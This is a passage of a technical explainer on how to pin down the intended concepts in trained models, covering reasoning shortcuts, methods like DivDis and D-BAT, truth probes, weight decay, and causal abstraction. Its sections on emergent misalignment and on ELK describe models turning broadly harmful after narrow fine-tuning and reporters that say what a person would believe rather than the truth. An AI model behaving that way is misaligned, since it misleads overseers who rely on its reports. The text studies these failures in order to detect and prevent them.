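With both rules, a red light on its own has only one possible reading, because no other combination means "stop" under the ordinary rule and "go" in an emergency. A scene with a pedestrian means "stop" under both rules, so the extractor can read it as "pedestrian only" or "both". All four remaining candidates therefore recognize every pedestrian, but when a pedestrian is present they may miss a red light or report one that isn't there.

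The concept labels leave only three candidates, but one of them maps a scene with a pedestrian and a red light to "red light only". In an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on despite the pedestrian. None of the four candidates that fit both rules would lead to this. The number of remaining candidates is therefore a poor guide to the harm they could cause.

A new example helps only if the remaining candidates disagree on it. Once the extractor fits both rules, a concept label for a scene with only a red light eliminates none of the four candidates, because they all already label that scene correctly. Asking whether there is a red light in a scene with only a pedestrian eliminates two of them. Asking the same question about a scene with both a red light and a pedestrian leaves only the intended remapping.

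### How many labels would it take?

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a formula for the effect of concept labels. Suppose N_y combinations of concepts lead to label y, and people have labeled the concepts for ν_y of those combinations. The number of remappings that fit is then

Π_y N_y^(N_y − ν_y)

In the driving example, labeling two of the three "stop" combinations leaves 3^(3 − 2) = 3 possible mappings. In BDD-OIA, the larger driving dataset, 280 combinations lead to "stop", so each one labeled divides the number of mappings by 280. Labeling 100 of them would reduce the number from roughly 10⁶⁹¹ to 10⁴⁴⁶. Eliminating every shortcut would require labels for all 287 combinations that lead to stopping or moving forward.

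The formula assumes that the extractor can learn any remapping, so a label for one combination provides no information about another. Each label provides more information if the extractor has to process each object separately, because it then can't interpret a pedestrian differently when there is a red light elsewhere in the image. Marconato and colleagues note in their 2026 review that this works well for images of separate digits. In street scenes, developers would first have to isolate each object, and the software that does this also makes mistakes.

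Extra tasks also vary in how much they help. In the earlier digit example, 60 readings fit the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The review considers a second label that records whether the first digit is larger than the second, which leaves 15 readings. Using the product as the second label instead leaves four, because multiplication, like addition, gives the same result in either order, so 4 and 5 can be swapped, and so can 3 and 2. The review mistakenly concludes that the product leaves only the correct reading. Using the sum, the product and the comparison together does leave only the correct one.

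### Training models to disagree

We can list all the candidates in the driving example and see where they differ. Listing them all is impossible for most neural networks, so researchers train a few candidates and search for inputs where their outputs differ.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method of this kind called DivDis. Their running example is a classifier that learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could recognize either the animal or the background, and a single labeled photograph of a cow in a desert would show which is intended. DivDis has three steps:

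1. Train one network with several output layers, or *heads*. Each head has to fit the labeled data, but the heads' predictions on a separate set of unlabeled inputs should be as close to statistically independent as possible.
2. Rank the unlabeled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, and ask a person to label the few at the top.
3. Keep the head that is most accurate on those labels.

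The training objective in the first step is to minimize

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

L(fᵢ) is the loss of head i on the labeled data. I(fᵢ; fⱼ) is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled data, which is zero when one head's prediction provides no information about the other's. The last term keeps the share of inputs that each head assigns to each class close to an expected share p(y). Without this term, a head could become independent of the others by giving every unlabeled input the same answer.

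Lee and colleagues train heads to be independent rather than to disagree as much as possible, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same feature, such as grass. Two such heads have high mutual information, which the objective penalizes.

They tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, which they altered so that every waterbird in the labeled data appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, DivDis with two heads reached 82.4% accuracy. Two independently trained networks reached only 36.0%, even though the researchers used the same procedure to choose between them. Labels for informative inputs help little if every candidate has learned to recognize the background.

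With four labels from the new data, DivDis outperformed two methods that trained on 128. It needs so few because it uses them only to choose the better of two heads, while the other methods have to learn the right feature from them.

The results were weaker on CelebA, a set of face photographs. When the researchers tuned each method using group labels, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the best competing method. When they tuned on average accuracy instead, DivDis still scored 55.0%, but the same competitor fell to 40.6%.

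### Other ways to find different candidates

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the candidates one after another. Their method, D-BAT, first trains a model in the usual way. It then trains a second model on the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabeled inputs. If the two models assign probabilities p₁ and p₂ to the same class, the penalty for one input is

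−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the models would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. If both models assign 0.9 to the same answer, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model assigns that answer 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. Suppose color and shape both reveal the label in the training data, and the first model uses only color. If the unlabeled data contain colors and shapes in other combinations, the second model will learn to use only shape.

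In an experiment with colored digits, an ordinary model was 12.3% accurate once the colors were random, and the better of the two D-BAT models was 90.2% accurate. D-BAT worked almost as well when the unlabeled images showed different digits from the test images. In a harder task, the model had to tell cars from trucks, and during training a digit next to each vehicle also revealed the answer. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3% with unlabeled pictures of cars and trucks, but only to 58.0% with unlabeled pictures of other things, such as frogs and cats. On Office-Home, a set of images of everyday items, the gain was less than one percentage point.

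D-BAT can also fail if the unlabeled inputs are easy to distinguish from the labeled ones. If the labeled statements are short and the unlabeled ones are long, a second truth probe could agree with the first on short statements and reverse its answers on long ones. It would meet the objective almost perfectly without learning another concept.

During training, Teney and colleagues penalize the squared cosine between the *input gradients* of every pair of models. An input gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to each part of its input. For a linear probe, the gradient with respect to the activations is the weight vector w, so the penalty would push the probes to be perpendicular. In the earlier example with h = (t, k), the truth probe (1, 0) and the belief probe (0, 1) are perpendicular.

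Perpendicular probes can still give identical answers if their weights differ only in directions along which activations never vary. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which keeps the gradients close to directions in which natural inputs vary. They estimate these directions from unlabeled data, ideally including the kinds of input the model will later receive. If those data contained only uncontroversial statements, the activations in the example would vary only along (1, 1), and the method would do nothing to separate truth from belief.

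The number of models matters too. Teney and colleagues built a test from collages in which four images each predict the label, so a method that trains only two models can't find a separate model for each image. DivDis can train more than two heads, and in a two-dimensional example, 20 linear heads covered the full range of classifiers that fit the data. Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with a 2021 method by Teney and others, which scored 33.4% on the altered bird photographs when limited to two models. But Teney and colleagues note that this method needs a very large number of models.

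### Disagreeing only where it matters

Training models to disagree on all the unlabeled data can push them away from the right concepts. Suppose truth and common belief agree on 90% of the unlabeled statements, and half of the statements are true. The predictions of a perfect truth probe and a perfect belief probe then share about 0.53 bits of mutual information. DivDis would penalize the pair for this mutual information, and D-BAT would penalize it for agreeing on the 90%, even though the pair contains the right candidate.

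Stuart Armstrong and colleagues have worked on a related problem they call *concept extrapolation*, extending a concept to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. One of their examples is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same rewards. When the coin is somewhere else, a standard agent runs to the right and picks up the coin only by accident.

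Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), uses levels with the coin in other places but without rewards. These levels show that there are two possible goals, but not which one the designers intended. The designers could settle that by answering one question. An agent that couldn't ask could pursue both goals by collecting the coin and then going to the right. This is possible only because the two goals don't conflict. A truth probe and a belief probe would give different verdicts on "bats are blind", so no single verdict could match both.

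A 2025 version of ACE encourages candidates to disagree confidently on only some of the unlabeled inputs. This avoids penalizing two correct concepts for agreeing on ordinary cases, but the developer may have to estimate how often the concepts should differ.

### Reporting which concepts are uncertain

Developers who can't eliminate every shortcut may still be able to find out which concepts are affected. BEARS, a method Marconato and colleagues describe in their review, trains an ensemble of concept extractors and averages their outputs. An extra loss term encourages the extractors to learn different remappings, whereas the reward model ensembles differed only in their random seeds.

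For example, the four candidates that fit both driving rules all recognize every pedestrian, so their average assigns a probability of 1 to "pedestrian" whenever there is one. But when a pedestrian is present, two candidates indicate a red light and two don't, so the average probability of a red light is 0.5. A developer would learn that the pedestrian output is reliable and that the next question should be about red lights in scenes with pedestrians.

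A single extractor is much less informative, because these systems tend to be very confident even about concepts they have learned incorrectly. According to the review, asking people to label the concepts that BEARS is most uncertain about works better than choosing concepts by an ordinary system's uncertainty. Ensembles of five to ten extractors were large enough in practice. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains a single, more flexible extractor, and its concepts were at least as accurate on unfamiliar data.

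BEARS doesn't eliminate any shortcuts and, like the reward model ensembles, it can't reveal a mistake that all its members share.

### What does each method cost?

The review compares ten ways of reducing shortcuts. These are the main trade-offs for six of them:

| Method | Extra labels? | Guaranteed to reduce the count? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Yes | Yes | May require labels for every combination |
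| Extra tasks | Yes | Yes | It can be hard to find tasks that remove all the shortcuts |
| Prototypes (a few labeled examples of each concept) | A few | Yes | Each concept must form a distinct cluster in the network's representations |
| Reconstructing the input from the concepts | No | Yes | Impractical for complex images |
| Processing objects separately | No | Yes | Someone has to isolate the objects first |
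| Spreading predictions across many concept combinations | No | No | The concepts can be varied and still be wrong |

Reconstruction shows the limits of methods that need no extra labels. It eliminates remappings that merge two combinations into one, because a decoder couldn't recover which of the two the image had shown. In the driving example, this reduces the 27 candidates to 3! = 6. One of the six swaps pedestrians with red lights, and reconstruction can't eliminate it because the swap loses no information.

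Marconato and colleagues also tested reconstruction in a small experiment. They trained a network to predict whether three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. In this task, 4⁴ · 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings give the right labels, and 4! · 4! = 576 of them also allow perfect reconstruction. The trained network learned the wrong bits with or without the reconstruction term.

Even the methods that use labels have a mixed record. Concept labels and prototypes removed all the shortcuts in several benchmarks based on arithmetic or simple shapes. Researchers had tried four of the ten methods on BDD-OIA, including these two, and none removed them all. Combining methods can help, but some conflict. For example, concept labels train an extractor to be confident, so they work against a penalty that keeps it from becoming confident.

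### When the answers don't settle the question

Developers can't always get inputs on which the candidates differ. For some ties, such as the swapped digits, no such inputs exist. For truth probes, negated statements are easy to write, but examples of a new kind of deception may not exist until a model has deceived someone. Training on every known kind of deception doesn't solve this, since jointly trained truth probes did poorly on tasks left out of their training.

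Even with the right inputs, choosing the best candidate helps only if a good one is available. The queried labels can partly reveal when none is. If there are two possible answers and two heads disagree on every queried input, exactly one head is right each time, so their accuracies add up to 100% and the winner scores at least 50%. A winner that is right on 15 of 16 inputs has probably learned something close to the target concept, but one that is right on 9 of 16 may be little better than the other head.

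This check assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose one head tracks truth, another tracks common belief, and the labeler shares some common misconceptions. DivDis will select statements such as "bats are blind" for labeling, because the heads differ on them. It then keeps the head that matches more of the labels, which will be the belief head if the labeler is wrong about most of these statements.

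More labels can make this outcome more likely. Suppose the labeler is wrong about 60% of the misconceptions, and the errors are independent. The belief head then wins outright 72% of the time with 16 labels and about 97% of the time with 100. If the labeler is wrong about only 30% of them, the belief head wins 3% of the time with 16 labels, and more labels lower that chance further.

A labeler's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. If misconceptions make up 1% of all statements and the labeler is wrong about 60% of those but nothing else, the labeler is 99.4% accurate. Choosing statements at random doesn't help either. The two heads get the same score on every statement where they agree, so which one scores higher still depends on the misconceptions.

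According to the 2026 review, some researchers use large pretrained models to produce concept labels cheaply. This carries the same risk, because the labels will favor a candidate mapping that learned the labeling model's mistakes from similar training data.

Developers can reduce the risk by getting labels from a source that is unlikely to share the candidates' mistakes. For "bats are blind", that source could be a zoologist or a published experiment on bats' eyesight. Finding such a source is much harder when the target concept is something like "honest" and the only evidence is human judgment.

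## Can a preference for simpler or more natural mappings decide?

A preference for simpler mappings can usually pick one candidate, but it picks the intended one only if that is also the simplest by the measure in use. Every training method has some such preference, even if nobody chose it. It can come from the network's architecture, a penalty on the weights or the starting weights, which is why the pretraining seed affected which answers Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models selected.

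### How a penalty breaks a tie

The most common penalty, called L2 regularization or weight decay, adds the squared length of the weight vector to the loss. To fit a probe with it, a researcher minimizes

L(w, b) + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose we split w into two perpendicular parts, u and v, where v lies along directions in which the training activations don't vary. Changing v shifts every score by the same constant, which b can cancel, so the loss depends only on u. The penalty depends on both parts:

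λ‖w‖² = λ‖u‖² + λ‖v‖²

The minimum therefore has v = 0, which is why such a penalty selects the earlier probe (1, 0, 0) over (1, 0, 5).

The penalty also shrinks weights along directions in which the activations vary only slightly. If the loss is the mean squared error and the activations have variance s² along one of their principal directions, the penalty multiplies the weight in that direction by

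s²/(s² + λ)

With λ = 0.01, this factor is 0.99 for an activation with a variance of 1. For an activation spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.003, so the penalty removes almost all of the weight, even if that activation carries the target concept.

Gradient descent breaks ties even without a penalty. If the training activations average to zero, each training step adds a weighted sum of them to w, which leaves v unchanged. A probe that starts with w = 0 therefore keeps v = 0. If the starting weights are random, v keeps its random starting value, so the seed determines how the probe responds to new inputs that vary in directions where the training activations did not.

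When two features always occur together, an L2 penalty favors the one that the network stores with larger activations. Suppose the activations are h = (A·t, B·k), where t stands for truth and k for common belief, as before. In the training data t = k, so every activation vector is a multiple of (A, B), and the penalized weight vector is too. For "bats are blind", with t = −1 and k = +1, the score is proportional to

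B² − A²

The verdict is "false", which is correct, only if A is larger than B. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which favors sparse probes, also selects the feature with larger activations. If A = B, this penalty is the same for every blend (a, 1 − a) with a between 0 and 1, so it doesn't break the tie.

This may help explain the reversed truth probes that Poulis and colleagues found in early layers. At layer 7, for example, the direction for "city and country match" was stronger than the general truth direction. If the two are roughly perpendicular, a penalized probe fitted on affirmative statements would rely more on the stronger one and score negated statements with the wrong sign.

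### Which way does training lean by default?

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when more complex ones fit equally well. It often leads to shortcuts, because the intended concept can be harder to compute than a feature that occurs alongside it. In Pagliardini and colleagues' experiment with colored digits, for example, the ordinary model relied on color instead of shape.

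Fine-tuning can also favor a simpler but worse solution. In *emergent misalignment*, developers fine-tune a language model on a narrow kind of harmful output, such as insecure code, and the model begins to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. Because the training examples all come from one domain, they fit at least two policies, such as "write insecure code" and "be harmful in every domain".

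*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Turner and colleagues and by Soligo and colleagues, which found the broad effect across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. It appeared even with a single *rank-1 adapter*, which changes one weight matrix W to

W + b·aᵀ

For an input x to that layer, the adapter adds the vector b multiplied by the number a·x. If b pushes the model toward harmful output, a narrow solution also needs a·x to be close to zero for every prompt outside the training domain. The general solution doesn't have to meet that condition, which may make it easier to find. This is one possible explanation, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause as contested.

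If narrow solutions were easy to reach, changing how the learning rate varies during training might sometimes produce one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning rate schedules on one combination of model and domain. No run behaved better in other domains while reaching a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with a default preference for the general solution, but it doesn't rule out a narrow one, because every run used the same kind of training data.

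The pretrained model also affects how harm spreads. Zhang and colleagues could use the activations a question produced before fine-tuning to predict how aligned the model's answer would be afterward. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in fairly similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test questions. A purely narrow change should affect the unrelated questions much less.

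*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares four ways to prevent broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow task. Three are a KL penalty for moving away from a safe model, a penalty for changing the model's internal features, and steering with an "evil" vector during training. The fourth mixes in examples from a general instruction-following dataset. This worked best overall when the examples were chosen by the gap between how well an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them. Such examples give the model direct evidence against the general solution, which a preference for small changes does not.

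Researchers disagree about how stable emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few examples of good behavior seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the measured effect changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same outputs. The broad effect is common, but its measured size and persistence are therefore weak evidence about which solution a model has learned.

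### Reading each concept from its own part of the scene

Restricting the architecture can eliminate every wrong candidate if the restriction matches the task. In the driving example, 27 remappings fit the ordinary rule because the extractor could use the whole scene for both concepts. Suppose instead that it reads "pedestrian" only from the part of the image showing the road and "red light" only from the part showing the traffic light. Let p and r be 1 when there is a pedestrian or a red light, and 0 otherwise. Every possible remapping then has the form

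α(p, r) = (α₁(p), α₂(r))

Each of α₁ and α₂ can copy its input, reverse it, always output 0 or always output 1. This leaves 4 × 4 = 16 remappings, compared with 256 before. We can then use the labels to find the ones that fit:

- A scene with neither hazard is labeled "go", so α₁(0) = 0 and α₂(0) = 0.
- A scene with only a pedestrian is labeled "stop". Since α₂(0) = 0, the pedestrian output has to be on, so α₁(1) = 1.
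- By the same reasoning, a scene with only a red light requires α₂(1) = 1.

Only the intended remapping is left, so the count falls from 27 to 1 without any concept labels. The extractor can't swap the two concepts because neither output has access to the other's evidence.

This result depends on the training data and the rule. If no training scene contained a pedestrian without a red light, α₁(1) could be 0 or 1, and one of the two remaining candidates would never detect pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which the rule causes the problem. The label indicates whether two bits differ, and the extractor reads each bit separately. Flipping both bits leaves every label unchanged, so one shortcut remains.

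Their review also describes a 2023 theorem for systems that apply the same extractor to each of k objects. Suppose the rule gives a different label for each value when all k objects have that value. Sums of two digits meet this condition, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 are all different. As the label error becomes small, the concept error is then at most a constant multiplied by

(label error)^(1/k)

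With two digits, making the label error 100 times smaller makes this bound 10 times smaller. Comparing two bits doesn't meet the condition because 0 and 0 give the same label as 1 and 1.

Separate processing requires someone to isolate the evidence for each concept, and it assumes that each part of the image contains no evidence for the other concept. If a pedestrian stands under the traffic light, the "red light" output could respond to the pedestrian. According to the review, researchers have not evaluated this method on the BDD-OIA driving scenes. The method did not remove all the shortcuts in tasks with colored squares, triangles and circles, where an object's shape and color occupy the same part of the image.

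It is harder to see how to apply this restriction to a language model. The activations at the end of a sentence combine information from all the preceding words, and there is no separate region of the input for honesty.

### What the model knows and what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines a particularly difficult tie. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A *predictor* receives the start of a security video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. Some actions could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the predicted video would look fine even though the diamond was gone.

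To find out what happened, developers train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal variables z and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to label correctly. Two reporters fit these labels equally well:

- The **direct translator** converts z into the concepts people use and answers from those. If the predictor represents the theft, the answer is "no".
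- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. If the theft is undetectable, the answer is "yes".

The two reporters differ in the same way as the truth and belief probes, and labeling mistakes likewise favor the human simulator.

Harder training examples may not solve the problem. To create one, a person could secretly tamper with the camera and then supply the correct label, which an ordinary observer would get wrong. A reporter could still answer correctly by simulating a more careful person who checks for every kind of tampering that people might think of. It would fail when the AI system found a method of tampering that no person would consider.

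### Penalizing the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a penalty that would favor the direct translator. They begin with complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while a translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. Let H be the complexity of the simulator and D(N) the complexity of the translator for a predictor with N variables. The penalty favors the translator if

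D(N) < H

Their counterexample is a predictor so large, or so unlike human thinking, that D(N) exceeds H. H depends on the human model and stays the same as the predictor grows. If a predictor represented the room as atoms or physical fields, for example, translating that representation into the number of people in the room might be very complicated. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this example isn't particularly realistic, but they expect other mismatches between human and machine concepts to have a similar effect. They think the same counterexample applies to early stopping and weight decay.

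Ordinary regularization can still remove some bad reporters. Christiano and colleagues expect it to rule out one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". That exception adds complexity without any benefit in training, whereas the human simulator may be simpler than the correct reporter.

A penalty on computation could favor the translator for a different reason. The predictor has already computed what happened, so a translator can reuse its results, while a simulator has to compute what a person would conclude. However, a translator for a predictor with 10¹³ variables may have to examine many of them for each question. If the human reasoning needed for the training questions is easy, the simulator takes less computation. Making the questions harder doesn't necessarily help, because some, such as what an encrypted message says, could be too hard for both reporters. Christiano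 and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive, since a suitable dataset might give the translator a large enough advantage.

They also consider penalizing a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor may represent the theft before it computes what the camera will show, whereas a human simulator needs the finished video. But if a robber disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond, the predictor can compute what a person will believe before it can compute what is true. In a neural network, this penalty would resemble a preference for probes on earlier layers. For Poulis and colleagues' truth probes, it would have favored the layers whose probes reversed their answers on negated statements.

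Another proposal is to penalize reporters that work with many predictors, because a translator depends on a predictor's internal details and so should work with only a few. A bad reporter could get around this by checking for one particular predictor and giving nonsensical answers with any other. Developers could also penalize inconsistent answers, such as reporting a theft in one scene but not in a nearly identical scene where the theft is harder to see. A bad reporter might learn to keep its false answers consistent, although Christiano and colleagues say their argument for this is far from watertight.

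The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations a person would consider possible. Its answers vary without revealing what the predictor represents.

ARC rejects a method if it fails in any conceivable case, however unlikely, so these counterexamples show only that none of the penalties is guaranteed to work. They leave open whether training would usually produce a human simulator. In 2021, Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that a solution exists for even the worst case. There is little direct evidence about which reporter real training would produce. In one related test, where literal truth conflicted with a user's expectations, Ying and colleagues'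 truth probes tracked neither reliably.

### Are some concepts natural enough to be shared?

Some concepts may be so useful for describing the world that any good model has to contain them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions under which this is provably true. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the relationship between the parts with a *latent variable* (Λ_A for Alice, Λ_B for Bob), which the agent infers rather than observes directly.

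Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ_A, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ_A) = P(X₁ | Λ_A) · P(X₂ | Λ_A).
- **Redundancy.** We can determine Λ_A from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ_A | X₁) = H(Λ_A | X₂) = 0, where H is entropy, the average remaining uncertainty in bits.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. We can determine it from any sizable region of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed motion of molecules in one region gives us almost no further information about those in a distant region.

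Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ_A is a natural latent and Λ_B satisfies mediation, then Λ_A is a function of Λ_B:

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) = 0

This is because X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information about Λ_A, so they share that information. Mediation means Λ_B accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so it must contain Λ_A too. Bob's variable Λ_B can also include other information and use a completely different format.

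The converse also holds. If Alice wants this guarantee for every variable Bob might use, her variable Λ_A must be a natural latent. Bob could use X₁, which satisfies mediation trivially, so Λ_A must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so Λ_A must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these requirements are the redundancy condition.

Real concepts will rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the approximate version of the theorem matters more in practice. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation with an error of at most ε_med, and Alice's satisfies redundancy with an error of at most ε_red, both in bits, then

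H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Bob's variable is the bias, and Alice's is whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, so the redundancy error is about 0.058 bits. The mediation error is zero. Given these errors, knowing Bob's variable leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, down from about 1 bit.

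A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two people's verdicts on whether an answer is helpful. Each says "yes" half the time, and they agree on 90% of answers. Neither verdict determines the other, so only a constant satisfies redundancy exactly, and a constant can't explain why the verdicts agree. If Alice uses the first person's verdict as her variable, the redundancy error is 0.47 bits and the bound is 0.94 bits. Her variable has only 1 bit of uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about it.

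Larger groups would help. If X₁ and X₂ are the verdicts of two panels of 1,000 people, and every level of approval is equally likely, the calculation is the same as for the coin. But the shared concept would then be "most people call this helpful". If the panels judged truth instead, the shared concept would be "most people believe this", which an overseer needs to distinguish from truth. The choice of observables affects which concept the theorem applies to.

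The vault example has a similar problem. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two halves of the security video. If a theft is undetectable, neither half shows whether the diamond is still there, so the diamond's location doesn't satisfy redundancy. The location might satisfy it if X₁ and X₂ were other observables, such as the weight on the pedestal and the contents of the robber's bag, but the theorem would then require the person and the AI system to make the same predictions about those observables.

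### From the theorem to real networks

The theorem applies to idealized agents with explicit probability models, and even its approximate form assumes that the agents agree on their predictions. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to learn natural latents, though they don't prove that neural networks do. Their reason is that a natural latent contains the least information that can explain how the observables are related, so a system with limited capacity might use it as an efficient summary.

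As evidence that concepts converge in practice, they note that children learn words from a few examples and that neural networks contain many features people can interpret. They also cite the success of joining and merging networks, and Huh and colleagues' work on the Platonic representation hypothesis. Joining networks is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Smith and colleagues could stitch together networks that relied on entirely different features. None of these observations shows that a particular concept, such as honesty, meets the two conditions.

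Even when a concept meets the theorem's conditions, the theorem proves only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The translation could also be very complicated, as in ARC's counterexample to the complexity penalty. A developer who fits it from a limited set of examples may again find several functions that fit equally well.

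## Can experiments inside the network decide?

Experiments inside a network can rule out mappings to features that the network doesn't use, but many mappings often pass the same experiments. A probe can succeed by finding any feature that accompanies the concept. But if the network uses certain activations to represent a concept, changing them should change its output in a predictable way.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

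*Causal abstraction* makes this idea precise. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that could explain the network's behavior and maps each of its variables to a group of activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations.

The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a task in which each input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁) and whether the second does (Y₂), then checks whether Y₁ and Y₂ are the same.

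Suppose a researcher maps Y₁ to the first four activations in a hidden layer and Y₂ to the next four. One test of Y₁ goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a *base* input: triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false".
2. Run it on a *source* input: square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "false". Record the first four activations.
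3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the first four activations with the recorded ones.

In the algorithm, this swap changes Y₁ to "no match". Y₂ was already "no match", so the answer becomes "true". The mapping passes if the network's answer also changes to "true". Both inputs give "false" on their own, so the mapping can't pass just because the network copies the source's answer.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs and 81² = 6,561 base-source pairs for each variable. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement this algorithm, and it passes every test.

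In trained networks, a variable is often spread across many activations. Researchers can then swap only the part that lies along a direction v of length 1:

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)·v

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such directions by adjusting them until the swaps have the intended effect. The result is another fitted mapping, so several mappings may fit equally well.

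### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1.

They first took an algorithm and searched for groups of neurons that could represent its variables. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, not counting redundant variants. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the swaps could not show which one the network used or which neurons represented its variables.

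They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits. For each one, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. These readings did not have to pass swap tests, so the 159 mappings are stronger evidence that interventions do not narrow the possibilities to one explanation.

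In 12 of the 24 readings of a circuit from a second XOR network, one neuron computes "the inputs are not both 1", and in the other 12 it computes "neither input is 1". The neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when one is, and highest when neither is. A cut-off between the lowest two levels gives the first function, and a cut-off between the highest two gives the second. The two readings therefore conflict whenever exactly one input is 1.

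Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks and varied their size and training:

- **Size.** As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.
- **Number of tasks.** Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate. The decrease was statistically significant up to four gates but not beyond.
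- **Noise.** Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of readings.

Extra tasks reduced the number of possible explanations, much as a second driving rule eliminated most of the shortcuts in the ambulance example. But neither extra tasks nor a preference for the smallest circuit reduced them to one.

The researchers acknowledge that larger networks trained on richer data may behave differently from these tiny ones. But when they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, so using real images doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity.

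### When the mapping can be arbitrarily complex

DAS normally uses linear mappings, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the mapping can be any invertible function φ that converts the activations into new coordinates. A researcher swaps some of these coordinates between inputs and uses φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into activations.

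They prove that, under five assumptions, *any* algorithm that solves the task has a mapping with an IIA of 100%:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
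- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because the activations identify the input. A flexible enough φ can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables from it and store each in its own coordinates. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can map the new coordinates to activations that lead to the required output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the mapping performs.

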